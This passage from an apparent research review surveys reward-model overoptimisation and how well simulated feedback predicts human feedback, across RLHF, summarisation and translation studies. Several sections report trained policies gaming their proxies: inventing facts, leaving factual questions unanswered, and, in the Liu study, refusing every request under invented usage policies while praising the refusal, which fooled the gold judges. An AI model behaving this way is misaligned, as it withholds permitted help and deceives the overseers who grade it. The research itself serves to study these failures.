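Dubois and colleagues saw the same rise and fall with human verdicts, so it is not an artefact of using a gold model. The numbers from Gao's experiment may still not hold for human raters. Its gold model and proxies were all GPT-3 models, so they probably share some errors. A proxy may therefore learn the gold model's judgements more easily than people's, and the decline could start sooner with human raters. The gold model's labels were also perfectly consistent, and the experiment cannot measure any gap between ratings and human intent.

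Gao and colleagues also cautioned that their formulas might break down for models that can manipulate the proxy, a limit that has since become important. They thought their own policies were too weak to do this.

### Later training runs

In most later experiments that trained a policy against a fixed proxy, the gold score rose and then fell. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the finding to direct preference optimisation and two related methods, which don't train a separate reward model. It reports consistent overoptimisation in models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters.

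Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied training in rounds, where the gold model labels the latest policy's answers and a new proxy learns from them. Gao and colleagues had modelled this case mathematically but not tested it. Their formula gives k rounds an extra gold score of βd log k, if α and β stay constant and the distances covered in successive rounds add up. This would make the peak k times as high, though they expected the formula to hold only up to some number of rounds. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 410-million-parameter policy and proxies of 70 or 160 million parameters. In the first round, the gold score collapsed after about 200 nats and ended below its starting point. Later rounds reduced the problem without eliminating it, and the improvement levelled off after the third. Policies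 that continued from where the previous round ended, as the formula assumes, often failed to recover from the first collapse.

How quickly overoptimisation occurs depends on what the proxy learns from. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), an expert model supplies both scores and written comments. A proxy that learned only from the scores led to overoptimisation within 200 training steps in every round, even though the proxy was updated each round. A proxy that also learned from the comments was much more robust.

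In these experiments, the gold judge also labels or supplies the proxy's training data. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead used a gold judge that had no part in the training. The proxy, a small commercial model called GPT-4o mini, checked answers against a written list of criteria, and a stronger model from another company, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the same answers every 20 steps. On medical questions, the gold score of an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at 31% around step 240 and averaged 28% over steps 400 to 600, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell much further, from 67.5% to about 46%. The gold scores of policies with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters also fell.

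Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used Gao's design with newer models. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict these scores without reasoning first, then trained three policies against these proxies. Most policies reached the maximum proxy score of 9, but every policy's gold score fell. As in Gao's 2022 experiments, a larger proxy delayed the fall and raised the peak gold score. Adding a KL penalty did not prevent the fall.

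Two experiments replaced the gold model with a more objective measure. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write short Python programs, and got the gold score by running each program against its tests. The proxy judged programs by surface features without running them. Over 400 steps, the proxy score rose from 0.44 to 0.62. The gold score peaked at 0.62 and then fell to 0.06, by which time the model was writing useless fragments of about 17 tokens.

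This is the sharpest fall in any of these experiments, but some of it probably comes from unstable training rather than from exploiting the proxy. In a comparison run that used the test results themselves as the reward, there was no proxy to exploit, and the gold score still fell from 0.69 to 0.46. Each figure also comes from a single run.

In the other experiment, the gold score never rose, because the reward had no connection to correctness. *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model for citations, legal jargon and length, and tested it on yes-or-no legal questions. Accuracy fell from 50%, which is chance, to 7%. Most of the fall came from missing answers rather than from the model becoming worse at law. The reward favoured responses longer than the 256-token limit, and the answer came last, so the limit cut it off. The share of responses with a usable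 answer fell from 90% to 11%. Of the about 35 usable answers that remained, 66% were right.

### Best-of-n with checked answers

Best-of-n is different. With this method, the gold score often levels off or keeps rising as far as anyone has measured.

Reddy M and Karmakar found both outcomes. In their first test, each task was to find a hidden program made from six simple operations, such as doubling or squaring a number. The gold score was the share of eight test inputs for which a candidate program gave the right output. The proxy score depended only on which operations a program contained and which were adjacent. Selecting by actual test results raised the gold score from 0.08 to 0.83 at n = 2,048. Selecting by the proxy raised the gold score until about n = 512, and then it fell to 0.10.

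They predicted that the fall would recur in a larger language with ten operations, but it did not. With a weak proxy, the gold score reached 0.19 at n = 256 and was 0.18 at n = 4,096, a difference that chance could easily explain. With a stronger proxy, the gold score rose from 0.06 at the start to 0.36 at n = 4,096, and was still rising.

Results on mathematics problems with known answers are similarly mixed. *AgentV-RL* (2026) compares several reward models that select among 32, 64 or 128 solutions. On problems from China's college entrance examination, accuracy with an older reward model, Math-Shepherd, fell from 43.1% to 41.4% and then 39.3% as the number of solutions increased. With a newer one, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, it rose from 50.9% to 54.3%. On the other three sets of problems, accuracy with Math-Shepherd did not fall steadily.

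Random errors did not push accuracy below the level without selection either, as the theory of random noise predicts. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) took 32 solutions to each of 512 school mathematics problems and reversed some of a perfect checker's verdicts at random. Best-of-32 was right 77% of the time with no reversals, 53% with one verdict in ten reversed, and 21% with half reversed, which is no better than picking a solution at random. The loss is large because hard problems have few correct solutions. If only one of the 32 is right, a checker that errs 10% of the time will typically pass about three wrong ones with it.

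A consistent error can be harmless too. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overrates every output by the same amount, which doesn't change which output best-of-n selects.

Checked answers are a better standard than a second reward model, but the checkers make mistakes too. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) points out that an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong if it came only after many failures. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. About 1% of the accepted answers are wrong if the model solves the problem half the time, but about half are wrong if it solves the problem once in 100 attempts. The gold score is therefore least reliable for hard problems at large n, where researchers most need it.

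### When the gold score stays high

Reinforcement learning doesn't always make the gold score fall. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained policies of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters against proxies of the same sizes, and averaged two 8-billion-parameter reward models for the gold score. With a KL penalty, the gold score rose and then levelled off while the proxy score kept climbing. By the end, 41% to 66% of the proxy score's rise had no matching rise in the gold score, with both measured in standard deviations.

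The unmatched share grew during training, which points to exploitation. In one run, it rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. An unmatched share alone is not a sign of overoptimisation. The purely noisy rater described earlier, whose scores have a correlation of 0.71 with quality, leaves 29% unmatched at every level of optimisation and never does harm.

Wang and colleagues credit the penalty for the plateau. That fits Gao's finding that a penalty works like early stopping, since a policy that stops changing near the peak doesn't go on to decline. With a looser penalty, the gold score fell slightly, by 0.07 standard deviations. The collapse in Wolf and colleagues' first round also happened under a very weak penalty. However, Liu and colleagues' result shows that a penalty does not always prevent a decline.

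The plateau also hid changes that most users would dislike. One proxy gave high scores to confident detail, and policies trained against it invented facts about nonexistent books, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of tests, up from 83% and 95% before training. The other gave high scores to responses that looked diligent, such as those explaining how to look something up. Policies trained against it left 67% and 98% of plain factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%. Few of the ordinary prompts used to compute the gold score involve such questions, so the change barely affected the average.

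A rising gold score can indicate a worse failure than a falling one. Liu and colleagues also trained proxies that reason in writing before they give a score, using the gold judge's reasoning as examples. With these proxies, the gold score never fell. It rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The researchers inspected more than 100 outputs from the best-scoring policy. In every one, it refused the request, invented a usage policy that prohibited exactly that request, and added a note praising the refusal as correct.

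An 8-billion-parameter policy had thus learned to deceive a gold judge 15 times its size, the kind of manipulation that Gao and colleagues had thought beyond their own models. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had not been used in the training. When GPT-4.1 compared answers on the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, the policy beat the baseline model about 90% of the time.

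The likely reason is that the proxy and the gold judge share errors. A proxy that imitates the judge's reasoning probably inherits its blind spots, so the same answers fool both. Reasoning proxies that had not learned from the judge's reasoning led to the usual fall in gold score. Agreement on ordinary answers did not predict this difference. A 14-billion-parameter proxy without reasoning, which received a list of criteria from the gold judge, scored 89.7 out of 100 for agreement with that judge, and the best reasoning proxy scored 89.3. The gold score fell with the first and rose with the second, but neither produced a policy worth using. The researchers rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to rule out the trick, but the judge still gave the refusals high scores.

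## Training the same system with simulated and with real raters

Experiments with a gold model can show how optimisation against a proxy goes wrong, but not what would have happened with human raters. The most direct way to find out is to train the same system once on simulated feedback and once on human feedback, then compare the results. If the starting model, the training method and the number of labels are the same, any difference in the results must come from the raters. Researchers rarely manage to keep everything else fixed, so interpreting a comparison requires knowing what else differed.

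### A review classifier against 5,000 human choices

With simulated feedback, Ziegler and colleagues needed 20,000 to 60,000 choices from their Amazon-review classifier to nearly match training directly on the classifier's score. They then showed hired labellers passages from books, each with four possible continuations, and asked them to pick the most "positive and happy" continuation.

A model trained on 5,000 of these human choices beat the starting model on 88% of 1,024 test passages, by majority vote of three labellers. It also beat a model trained on the classifier, by 77% to 23%.

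The classifier was trained on product reviews, which probably explains much of this gap. In one test passage, three characters approach the counter of a police station, and the model trained on human choices continued it with "He smiled at them and waved them in, his eyes twinkling". Product reviews seldom contain sentences like this, so the classifier had little chance to learn that they are cheerful. The labellers could also reject a continuation that was full of praise but made no sense in the story.

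The test somewhat favours the human-trained model, because the judges came from the same pool of labellers who supplied its training data. It shows that the classifier was a poor substitute for these labellers, but other readers might have seen less difference between the two models.

The simulation correctly predicted that the method would work, but it was a poor guide to how much feedback the team needed. With human raters, 5,000 choices worked about as well as 20,000 (the model trained on 20,000 won 52% of the time). The simulation used a smaller model and a stricter test of success, so the numbers are not fully comparable. Still, a team that had budgeted from the simulation alone would have paid raters for at least four times as many choices as it needed.

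### AlpacaFarm's ranking of methods

Dubois and colleagues compared several training methods. They first fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, an open-weight model from Meta, on 10,000 example answers. The resulting model wrote two answers to each of 10,000 further instructions. Crowdworkers chose the better answer in each pair, and so did the noisy simulator described earlier, with its 13 prompted raters and random reversals. Without the reversals, the 13 raters agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another crowdworker.

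The table shows how often each trained model beat a fixed reference model, OpenAI's Davinci003. In the middle column, simulated raters supplied the preferences used for training and judged the final comparisons. In the right-hand column, people did both. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Expert iteration fine-tunes the model on the winners of best-of-n sampling, and binary FeedME fine-tunes it on the preferred answer from each pair.

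| Method | Win rate with simulated raters | Win rate with people |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1,024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Fine-tuning on 52,000 example answers | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Starting model (10,000 example answers) | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6% | 37.9% |

The four methods that use preferences come in the same order in both columns. Only the starting model and the model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples swap places. PPO's gain over the starting model was also about the same, at 10 points in simulation and 11 with people. The simulation did not reveal that binary FeedME makes the model worse, because the simulated raters put it level with the starting model, whereas people put it 6 points below.

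Dubois and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.98 between simulated and human results, where 1 means identical rankings. That figure includes models the team did not train, such as GPT-4 and the original LLaMA. Human raters gave these models win rates from 7% to 70%, so almost any sensible judge would rank most of them correctly. For the six models in the table, the correlation is 0.94.

Two features of the experiment make the match a little less impressive. The team used simulation to find good settings for each method and then tried only settings in that range with people, so it could not tell whether other settings would have worked better with human feedback. Part of the agreement also comes from a preference for longer answers that the crowdworkers and the simulated raters shared. PPO increased the average length from 278 characters to about 640.

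### Faithful simulators and useful ones

Single GPT-4 prompts agreed with the crowdworkers about as well as the pool of 13 raters did, and one reached 68% agreement. GPT-4 was also much more consistent. One of its verdicts differed from the majority of three others 10% of the time, compared with 35% for people and 43% for the noisy simulator.

Models trained on GPT-4's choices showed no overoptimisation. Best-of-1,024 also appeared much better than PPO with this rater, the reverse of the result with human raters. Dubois and colleagues suggest that inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model, which the policy can exploit sooner. That is plausible, but consistency alone does not prevent overoptimisation, since Gao and colleagues found it with perfectly consistent labels. With GPT-4 as the rater, the decline may have started beyond the range that Dubois and colleagues tested.

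GPT-4's choices were better training data, though. When people judged the outputs, training on them raised the win rate from 44% to 50%, while training on the noisy simulator's choices left it at 43%. PPO on the noisy labels had gained 10 points when simulated raters judged it, but that gain disappeared with human judges, even though the same simulator had correctly ranked PPO as the best method.

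Dubois and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between faithfulness and performance. A simulator for research should reproduce people's inconsistency, because a method has to cope with it, but the same inconsistency makes training data less useful. If 80% of a rater's verdicts on a pair would favour answer A, reversing a quarter of all verdicts lowers that share to 65%. The margin over an even split falls from 30 points to 15, and detecting a margin half as large takes about four times as many labels. The 10,000 noisy choices were therefore about as useful as 2,500 clean ones.

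But noise cannot be the whole explanation, because people were almost as inconsistent as the noisy simulator, and training on their choices still gave the best model. People's errors largely average out to the preferences of the people who later judged the model, whereas a simulator's errors also include biases that more data would reinforce. The noisy simulator used other language models besides GPT-4, and their biases may have been worse. The experiment changed the raters and the amount of noise together, so it cannot separate their effects.

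A developer training a model directly on simulated feedback should therefore make the rater as accurate and consistent as possible, but should not expect to learn from it how far it is safe to optimise. Even with the consistent rater, a 5-point gap remained between simulated and human feedback.

### Star ratings at eBay

Human feedback is not always better than simulated feedback. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) tried to improve eBay's translations of product titles from English into Spanish. They had 148,000 ratings of one to five stars from shoppers, covering about 69,000 translated titles. They also simulated ratings for about 62,000 titles by using sentence-level BLEU to compare each machine translation with a human one.

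The researchers tried two ways to learn from these records. One makes highly rated translations more probable, and the other also trains a reward model to score new translations. The starting system had a BLEU score of 28.4 on a scale of 0 to 100. With simulated ratings, the two methods reached 30.2 and 31.1. With real star ratings, they reached only 28.2 and 28.4. The first method still reached 28.2 when the researchers shuffled the real ratings among the translations, so the system had learned nothing from the real ratings with that method.

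The shoppers' ratings had little to do with translation quality. When three bilingual annotators re-rated 1,000 titles, their average scores had a correlation of −0.05 with the shoppers' scores. Shoppers gave one listing for bush beans an average of 1 star, while the annotators gave it 4.7. Kreutzer and colleagues suggest that shoppers may have been reacting to the product, its photo or their purchase. But the annotators hardly agreed with one another either, so part of the problem is that product titles are mostly strings of keywords, which are hard to rate.

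Nguyen and colleagues' simulated star ratings did not reveal this, because their random errors averaged out to the right score, whereas the eBay ratings were wrong even on average.

The simulation also had two advantages unrelated to the reliability of its ratings. BLEU both supplied the simulated feedback and measured the results, so anything a system learned from that feedback would raise its score. The simulated ratings were also of the starting system's own translations, whereas shoppers had rated the output of a different system. These differences may account for some of the gap, but they do not explain why real ratings worked no better than shuffled ones.

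Feedback from shoppers' behaviour was more useful. When a shopper searched in Spanish and then clicked on a translated title, the click suggested that the product was what they wanted. The researchers collected 164,000 of these clicks and rewarded the system for using words from the shopper's query. If people search for a bicycle lock with the word "candado", for example, the title should use "candado" rather than "cerradura", another Spanish word for a lock. The share of query words in the translated titles rose from 46% to 68%, and BLEU rose from 28.4 to 34.5.

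Most of the improvement in BLEU, however, came from training on product titles, which the starting system had never seen, rather than from the feedback. Training on the same logged titles without rewarding the query words brought BLEU to 34.4 and the share of query words to 63%. The clicks therefore added about 5 percentage points to the share of query words, which the system was trained to increase, and almost nothing to BLEU.

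### More careful ratings

In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) collected better ratings to find out whether unreliable ones were the problem. Sixteen university students fluent in German and English rated 800 translated sentences from TED talks on a five-point scale. The researchers corrected for each student's tendency to rate high or low, averaged the ratings and trained a reward model on them. They trained another reward model on BLEU scores for the same 800 translations.

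Both reward models improved the translation system by about the same amount. BLEU rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with human ratings and to 28.2 with simulated ones. When other raters chose between two translations instead of scoring each one, BLEU reached 27.8, the same as with simulated choices. Simulation predicted the effect of training on these human ratings almost exactly, whereas at eBay it had predicted a gain that did not occur with real ratings.

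The results match partly because of the study's design. Eight hundred ratings are too few to train a reward model, so the researchers added 90,000 other translations with BLEU scores, which supplied about four in every five training batches. The "human" reward model therefore learned mostly from simulated ratings. The method that learns directly from the 800 ratings, without a reward model, gives a cleaner comparison. It reached 27.5 with either human or simulated feedback, a gain of half a point. BLEU was also the main measure of success, and human ratings may have improved qualities that BLEU does not capture.

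### Practising with simulated users

Simulating feedback for a chatbot requires writing the user's messages as well as judging the replies. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of simulated user matters. They used reinforcement learning to train copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant, each with a different simulated user. The same language-model judges scored all the conversations, so only the simulated user differed.

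One simulated user was a language model prompted to role-play a person who wants help. Another was the same model fine-tuned on real people's messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Afterwards, 283 people used the assistants to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Each person saw replies from two assistants side by side for at least five turns and picked the better reply each time.

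The assistant trained with the role-playing user beat the untrained assistant 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user beat the untrained assistant 58% of the time and the other trained assistant 57% of the time.

The usual automated test would have missed this. In conversations with the role-playing user, training raised the judges' score for the first assistant from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, about the same as the second assistant's 88.7. When the researchers paired both with other simulated users, the second assistant scored higher, by about 5 points with more elaborate versions of the role-playing user and by almost 10 with the fine-tuned user (82.5 against 72.9). Testing an assistant with a simulator it has not trained with is therefore a cheap way to detect this kind of failure, provided that this simulator is more realistic than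 the one used in training.

Making the role-playing user more elaborate helped less than training it on human data. On a benchmark of real users' requests, with other language models as graders, the assistant trained with the basic role-playing user beat the untrained one 55% of the time. Starting each conversation with a real person's first message raised this to 60%, and adding random personas, such as an impatient user, raised it to 61%. With the fine-tuned user, the win rate was 68%. Using a larger language model as the role-playing user made no significant difference, but fine-tuning a larger one increased the win rate to 75%. The fine-tuned user helped most with creative writing, role-play and editing, and made no clear difference in mathematics and programming, where the right answer depends little on how the user behaves.

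None of these assistants was trained with live people, so the study doesn't show how far the fine-tuned simulated user still falls short of them. Language models also supplied all the rewards. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) tried to get the reward from the simulated user as well. Their simulator rates each reply from 1 to 5 before writing the next message. WildChat has no such ratings, so they used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to infer them from each user's next message.

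In 909 other conversations that people had rated themselves, the simulator's ratings had a correlation of 0.38 to 0.40 with the real ones, depending on its size, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for prompted simulators of the same sizes. Both sets of correlations are modest, and the new simulator's advantage was smaller in training. A 1.5-billion-parameter assistant met 29% of the requirements on a benchmark's checklists before training, 41.4% after training on the new simulator's ratings and 40.5% after training on a prompted simulator's. Gemini 3.1 Pro also graded these results, so some of the gain may reflect its preferences. The clearest benefit was that training needed less than half the computing power, because it no longer required a separate judge.

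### Simulated customers and students

Other recent studies compare simulated users with real ones without training a system on either. They help explain why an assistant can do well in simulation but disappoint people.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares people with language models in the role of the customer in τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI customer service agent changes flight bookings or shop orders for a simulated customer. The study had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in the same 165 tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, completed 64% of tasks with people. It completed more with most general-purpose simulators, and 78% with some.

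The simulated customers were easier to serve than real ones because they tended to give all the necessary details at once and rarely complained when something went wrong. 49% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29%. An agent trained with such customers gets little practice at asking for missing information or calming someone down.

Simulated ratings were too generous as well. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as more human-like than people did, by 55% of the rating scale, although it slightly underestimated how often the agent had succeeded. The benchmark's automatic check, which compares the final database with the expected one, predicted people's opinions no better. Of the conversations that failed the check, people rated 71% as successful, and of those that passed, they rated a third as failures or only partial successes. Some of these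 people may have been wrong, since a customer cannot see whether the agent changed the right record.

Fine-tuning on real conversations did not help here. UserLM-8B, a simulator trained on WildChat, scored 62 out of 100 for overall similarity to people, while the best prompted model scored 76 and people compared with one another scored 93. Zhou and colleagues think small fine-tuned models struggle to follow a customer's detailed instructions. The kind of simulator that worked best for writing help was one of the less realistic ones for customer service, so developers need to check a simulator against people in the setting where they plan to use it.

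They also need to check it against more than one group of people. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, gave 18 of the benchmark's shopping tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with GPT-4o as the agent. They had chosen the tasks so that the agent's average success rate with simulated customers was 50%. With real people, it succeeded 51% of the time for speakers of Standard American English and 39% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52% and 33%, though the second rests on only 22 participants.

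The simulation was also wrong about which tasks were hard. On tasks where the agent had failed in all five simulated attempts, it succeeded with 31% of American users. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of five, it succeeded with 39%. Some of the first gap would appear even with a perfect simulator, because an agent that fails a task five times in a row may still succeed on the sixth attempt. That can't explain the second gap, where the success rate fell from 60% in simulation to 39% with real users.

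Students are even harder to simulate, because the simulation has to include the mistakes a tutor needs to see. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) had language models predict each student message in real online mathematics lessons. When the real student made an error, GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt made the same one only 2% of the time and mostly gave correct answers instead. The best fine-tuned model did so 8% of the time, and it was much closer to real students in style and in the purpose of each message.

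GPT-4.1 scored only 19% at reproducing a particular student's error, even when its prompt included a summary of how that student had behaved in the lesson. Another real student would often fail this test too, but a tutor trained with these simulated students would seldom encounter the mistakes it is supposed to correct.

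## Optimising an automated score and then asking people

Training a system once on simulated feedback and once on human feedback is expensive, so researchers more often optimise a system for an automated score, then ask people to compare its outputs with the original system's. This takes a few hundred human judgements instead of thousands, and it shows whether the outputs improved along with the score. It doesn't show whether human feedback would have worked better. Most of these studies also test the system only before and after optimisation. If people rate the final system as no better than the original, it may still have improved for a while and then declined.

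### Training summarisers for ROUGE

*A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) trained a neural network to summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The network first learned to predict each next word of summaries that people had written. Training then continued in one of two ways. The first used ROUGE-L as the only reward. The network wrote two summaries of each article, one by always choosing the most probable next word and one with some randomness. Training made the summary written with randomness more probable if it had the higher ROUGE-L score and less probable if it had the lower one. The second way combined this reward with further practice at predicting the next word.

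Raters hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk then scored summaries of 100 articles on a scale of 1 to 10, without knowing which model had written each summary. Five people rated each one.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | 38.3 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.2 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both combined | 39.9 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the highest ROUGE score wrote the worst summaries, which typically broke down into fragments towards the end. One summary of a report on a Formula One race included "Lewis Hamilton has" and "To lead 2,000 laps" as complete sentences, and ended with "And". It scored 50 on ROUGE-1, while the starting model's more coherent summary of the same article scored 42. ROUGE does not penalise bad grammar, and common words such as "in" and "and" are likely to appear somewhere in the reference, so these fragments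 presumably did little to lower the score. When Paulus and colleagues used ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

Readability fell by 2.6 points and relevance by only 0.8. ROUGE measures something close to relevance but hardly measures readability, so the result fits the model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in which optimising a score worsens whatever the score leaves out.

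The combined training kept about half of the gain in ROUGE-1, and people rated its summaries only about 0.3 points higher than the starting model's on a ten-point scale. Paulus and colleagues give no margin of error, so this improvement could be due to chance, though the fall in readability is too large for that. Next-word prediction works here much as a KL penalty does in later research, by keeping the model close to text that a person might write.

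Adding other scores to ROUGE also seems to help. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) combined a version of ROUGE that gives important words more weight with a score for whether the summary follows logically from the reference. In 100 comparisons, people found its summaries more readable and more relevant than those of an earlier model trained without a reward. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) rewarded summaries that let a program answer questions about the article, and people rated them significantly more relevant.

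Another problem with using ROUGE on these news articles is that the reference summaries are poor. Stiennon and colleagues found that their labellers preferred an article's first three sentences to its reference summary, by 6.23 to 5.54 on a seven-point scale. The three sentences were longer, but they still scored slightly higher, at 5.68, after adjusting for length. The team then read the 20 most lopsided of 143 cases. In 13, the reference omitted a key point, and in 10 it contained information not in the article. The news sites had written these texts as highlights to go with a headline, not as summaries. A model with a perfect ROUGE score would therefore write summaries that many readers found worse than the start of the article.

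### Selecting summaries by ROUGE or by a reward model

Stiennon and colleagues also compared ROUGE with their reward models as a way to select summaries. A 1.3-billion-parameter model wrote up to 2,048 summaries of each Reddit post, and the team kept the one that scored highest on ROUGE or on one of three reward models, a method called best-of-n. Labellers then compared the selected summaries with the posters' own. The comparison is fair even though ROUGE and the reward models have different scales, because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores.

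With ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and much lower than with any of the reward models, and then fell faster, even though ROUGE was computed against the author's own summary, which the reward models were not given. In principle, selecting by ROUGE from enough summaries would eventually return the author's summary. Even that would not be a very good result, since labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the authors' own 61% of the time.

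The reward models could also be over-optimised. The team trained policies against an earlier reward model with a range of KL penalties and asked labellers to judge the summaries from each. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, until higher reward went with lower human preference. Gao and colleagues later mapped this rise and fall in detail, using a gold model in place of human labellers. Labellers also rated summaries from best-of-n and reinforcement learning as similar in quality at the same average reward, although reinforcement learning had moved further from the starting policy, as it did in Gao's experiments.

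### Training a translator for BLEU

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes the neural network that replaced the older, phrase-based system in Google Translate. The Google team first trained the network on human translations, then continued training with a sentence-level version of BLEU as the reward. When they combined the predictions of eight English-to-French networks, this second stage of training raised BLEU on a public test set from 40.35 to 41.16.

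Raters fluent in both languages compared translations of 500 sentences on a scale from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). They gave the network an average of 4.46 before the BLEU training and 4.44 after it. A phrase-based system with a BLEU score of 37.0 got 3.87, and human translations got 4.82.

The team offered three possible explanations: that 500 sentences were too few, that the gain in BLEU was too small for people to notice, and that BLEU does not match what people see as quality. As a rough guide, BLEU rose by 3.35 points and the human score by 0.59 between the phrase-based system and the neural one. At that rate, a further 0.81 points of BLEU would have raised the human score by about 0.14, which a study of this size could miss. The result therefore suggests that any benefit was small, but it is only weak evidence that BLEU training does harm. The Google team doubted the benefit enough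 to leave BLEU training out of their experiments on the company's own, much larger data.

The raters were not fully reliable either. For the sentence "She was spotted three days later by a dog walker trapped in the quarry", one rater gave a perfect 6 to a phrase-based translation that contained grammatical mistakes and changed the meaning. The team included the example to show the problems with the scoring. They also noticed that raters did not always understand isolated sentences well enough to judge them.

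### Selecting translations with a learned metric

Learned metrics such as COMET match human judgement better than BLEU does, so developers now use them to select training data and to choose among candidate translations. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) study what happens when developers then evaluate the system with the same metric or a similar one. They call this metric interference.

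In their main experiment, a 7-billion-parameter translation model, Tower-v2, wrote 20 candidate translations of each text. The researchers chose among these by minimum Bayes risk decoding, which uses a metric to score each candidate with the others as references and selects the one with the highest average score. The method needs no human translation, so developers can use it in a finished product. The table shows the results from English to Chinese. BLEURT is another learned metric, and MetricX predicts errors, so a lower MetricX score is better.

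| Metric used for selection | COMET | BLEURT | MetricX | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2 | 72.9 | 1.40 | 43.2 | 44.5 |
| COMET | 88.4 | 72.6 | 1.30 | 39.8 | 40.2 |
| BLEURT | 87.1 | 74.3 | 1.29 | 38.9 | 39.1 |
| BLEU | 87.2 | 72.8 | 1.43 | 43.0 | 44.3 |

Selecting by COMET raised COMET by more than a point, but BLEU fell by more than four. When ordinary systems are compared, there is normally a better than 90% chance that people agree with a COMET difference that large. People didn't rate these translations, and we can't tell from either score whether they improved, because BLEU penalises correct paraphrases and COMET was used to select the translations.

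Pombal's team looked at individual translations to find out how selection had changed the scores. They first compared the 7-billion-parameter model with a version ten times larger, both without selection. COMET and chrF agreed on which translation was better more than 70% of the time. When the team compared the smaller model with and without COMET selection, the metrics agreed about 63% of the time, and in about a third of cases COMET rose while chrF fell. Even translations whose chrF score had not changed gained almost two COMET points on average.

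Selecting with one metric and evaluating with another works poorly when the two have learned from similar data. Selecting by BLEURT also inflated COMET scores relative to chrF, though less than selecting by COMET did. From English to Chinese, the disagreement between COMET and BLEURT was visible in the average scores. In the three other translation directions that the team tested, scores on all the learned metrics improved whichever of them was used for selection, so a developer who checked a second one would have taken the gain as confirmed.

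Optimising against language-model judges was no safer. When Prometheus 2, an open-weight judge, selected the Chinese-to-English translations, its average rating rose from 3.54 to 4.06, but COMET fell from 81.6 to 80.8 and chrF from 49.8 to 47.0.

Using a metric to choose training data caused less distortion. Pombal and colleagues trained a small model on 80,000 translations picked from 10 million. When the translations were picked at random, the model scored 76.8 on COMET and 21.7 on BLEU. When they were picked using COMETKiwi, a version of COMET that needs no reference translation, the model scored 79.3 and 26.2. BLEU wasn't used in the selection and works very differently from COMETKiwi, so its rise is fairly good evidence of a real improvement, even without human ratings. Each metric still tended to give its highest score to the model trained on its own picks, so the scores can't be used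 to determine which metric chooses the best data.

The human evidence comes from WMT's 2024 competition, where one entry was a Tower-v2 system that chose its translations with COMET. Automated metrics ranked it first in all 11 language pairs, but human judges did not. For the English-to-Chinese entries, Pombal's team found the same distortion between COMET and human scores as between COMET and chrF. Earlier studies that the team cites found that people do prefer translations chosen by minimum Bayes risk decoding to the model's default output, so selection helps, but by less than the metrics indicated.

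### Correcting the inflated score

Pombal and colleagues propose MintAdjust, a correction that needs no human ratings. It replaces a translation's COMET score with the COMET score expected of an ordinary translation with similar scores on other metrics. For example, if a selected translation has a COMET score of 90, but ordinary translations with similar chrF and MetricX scores average 87 on COMET, MintAdjust gives the selected translation 87.

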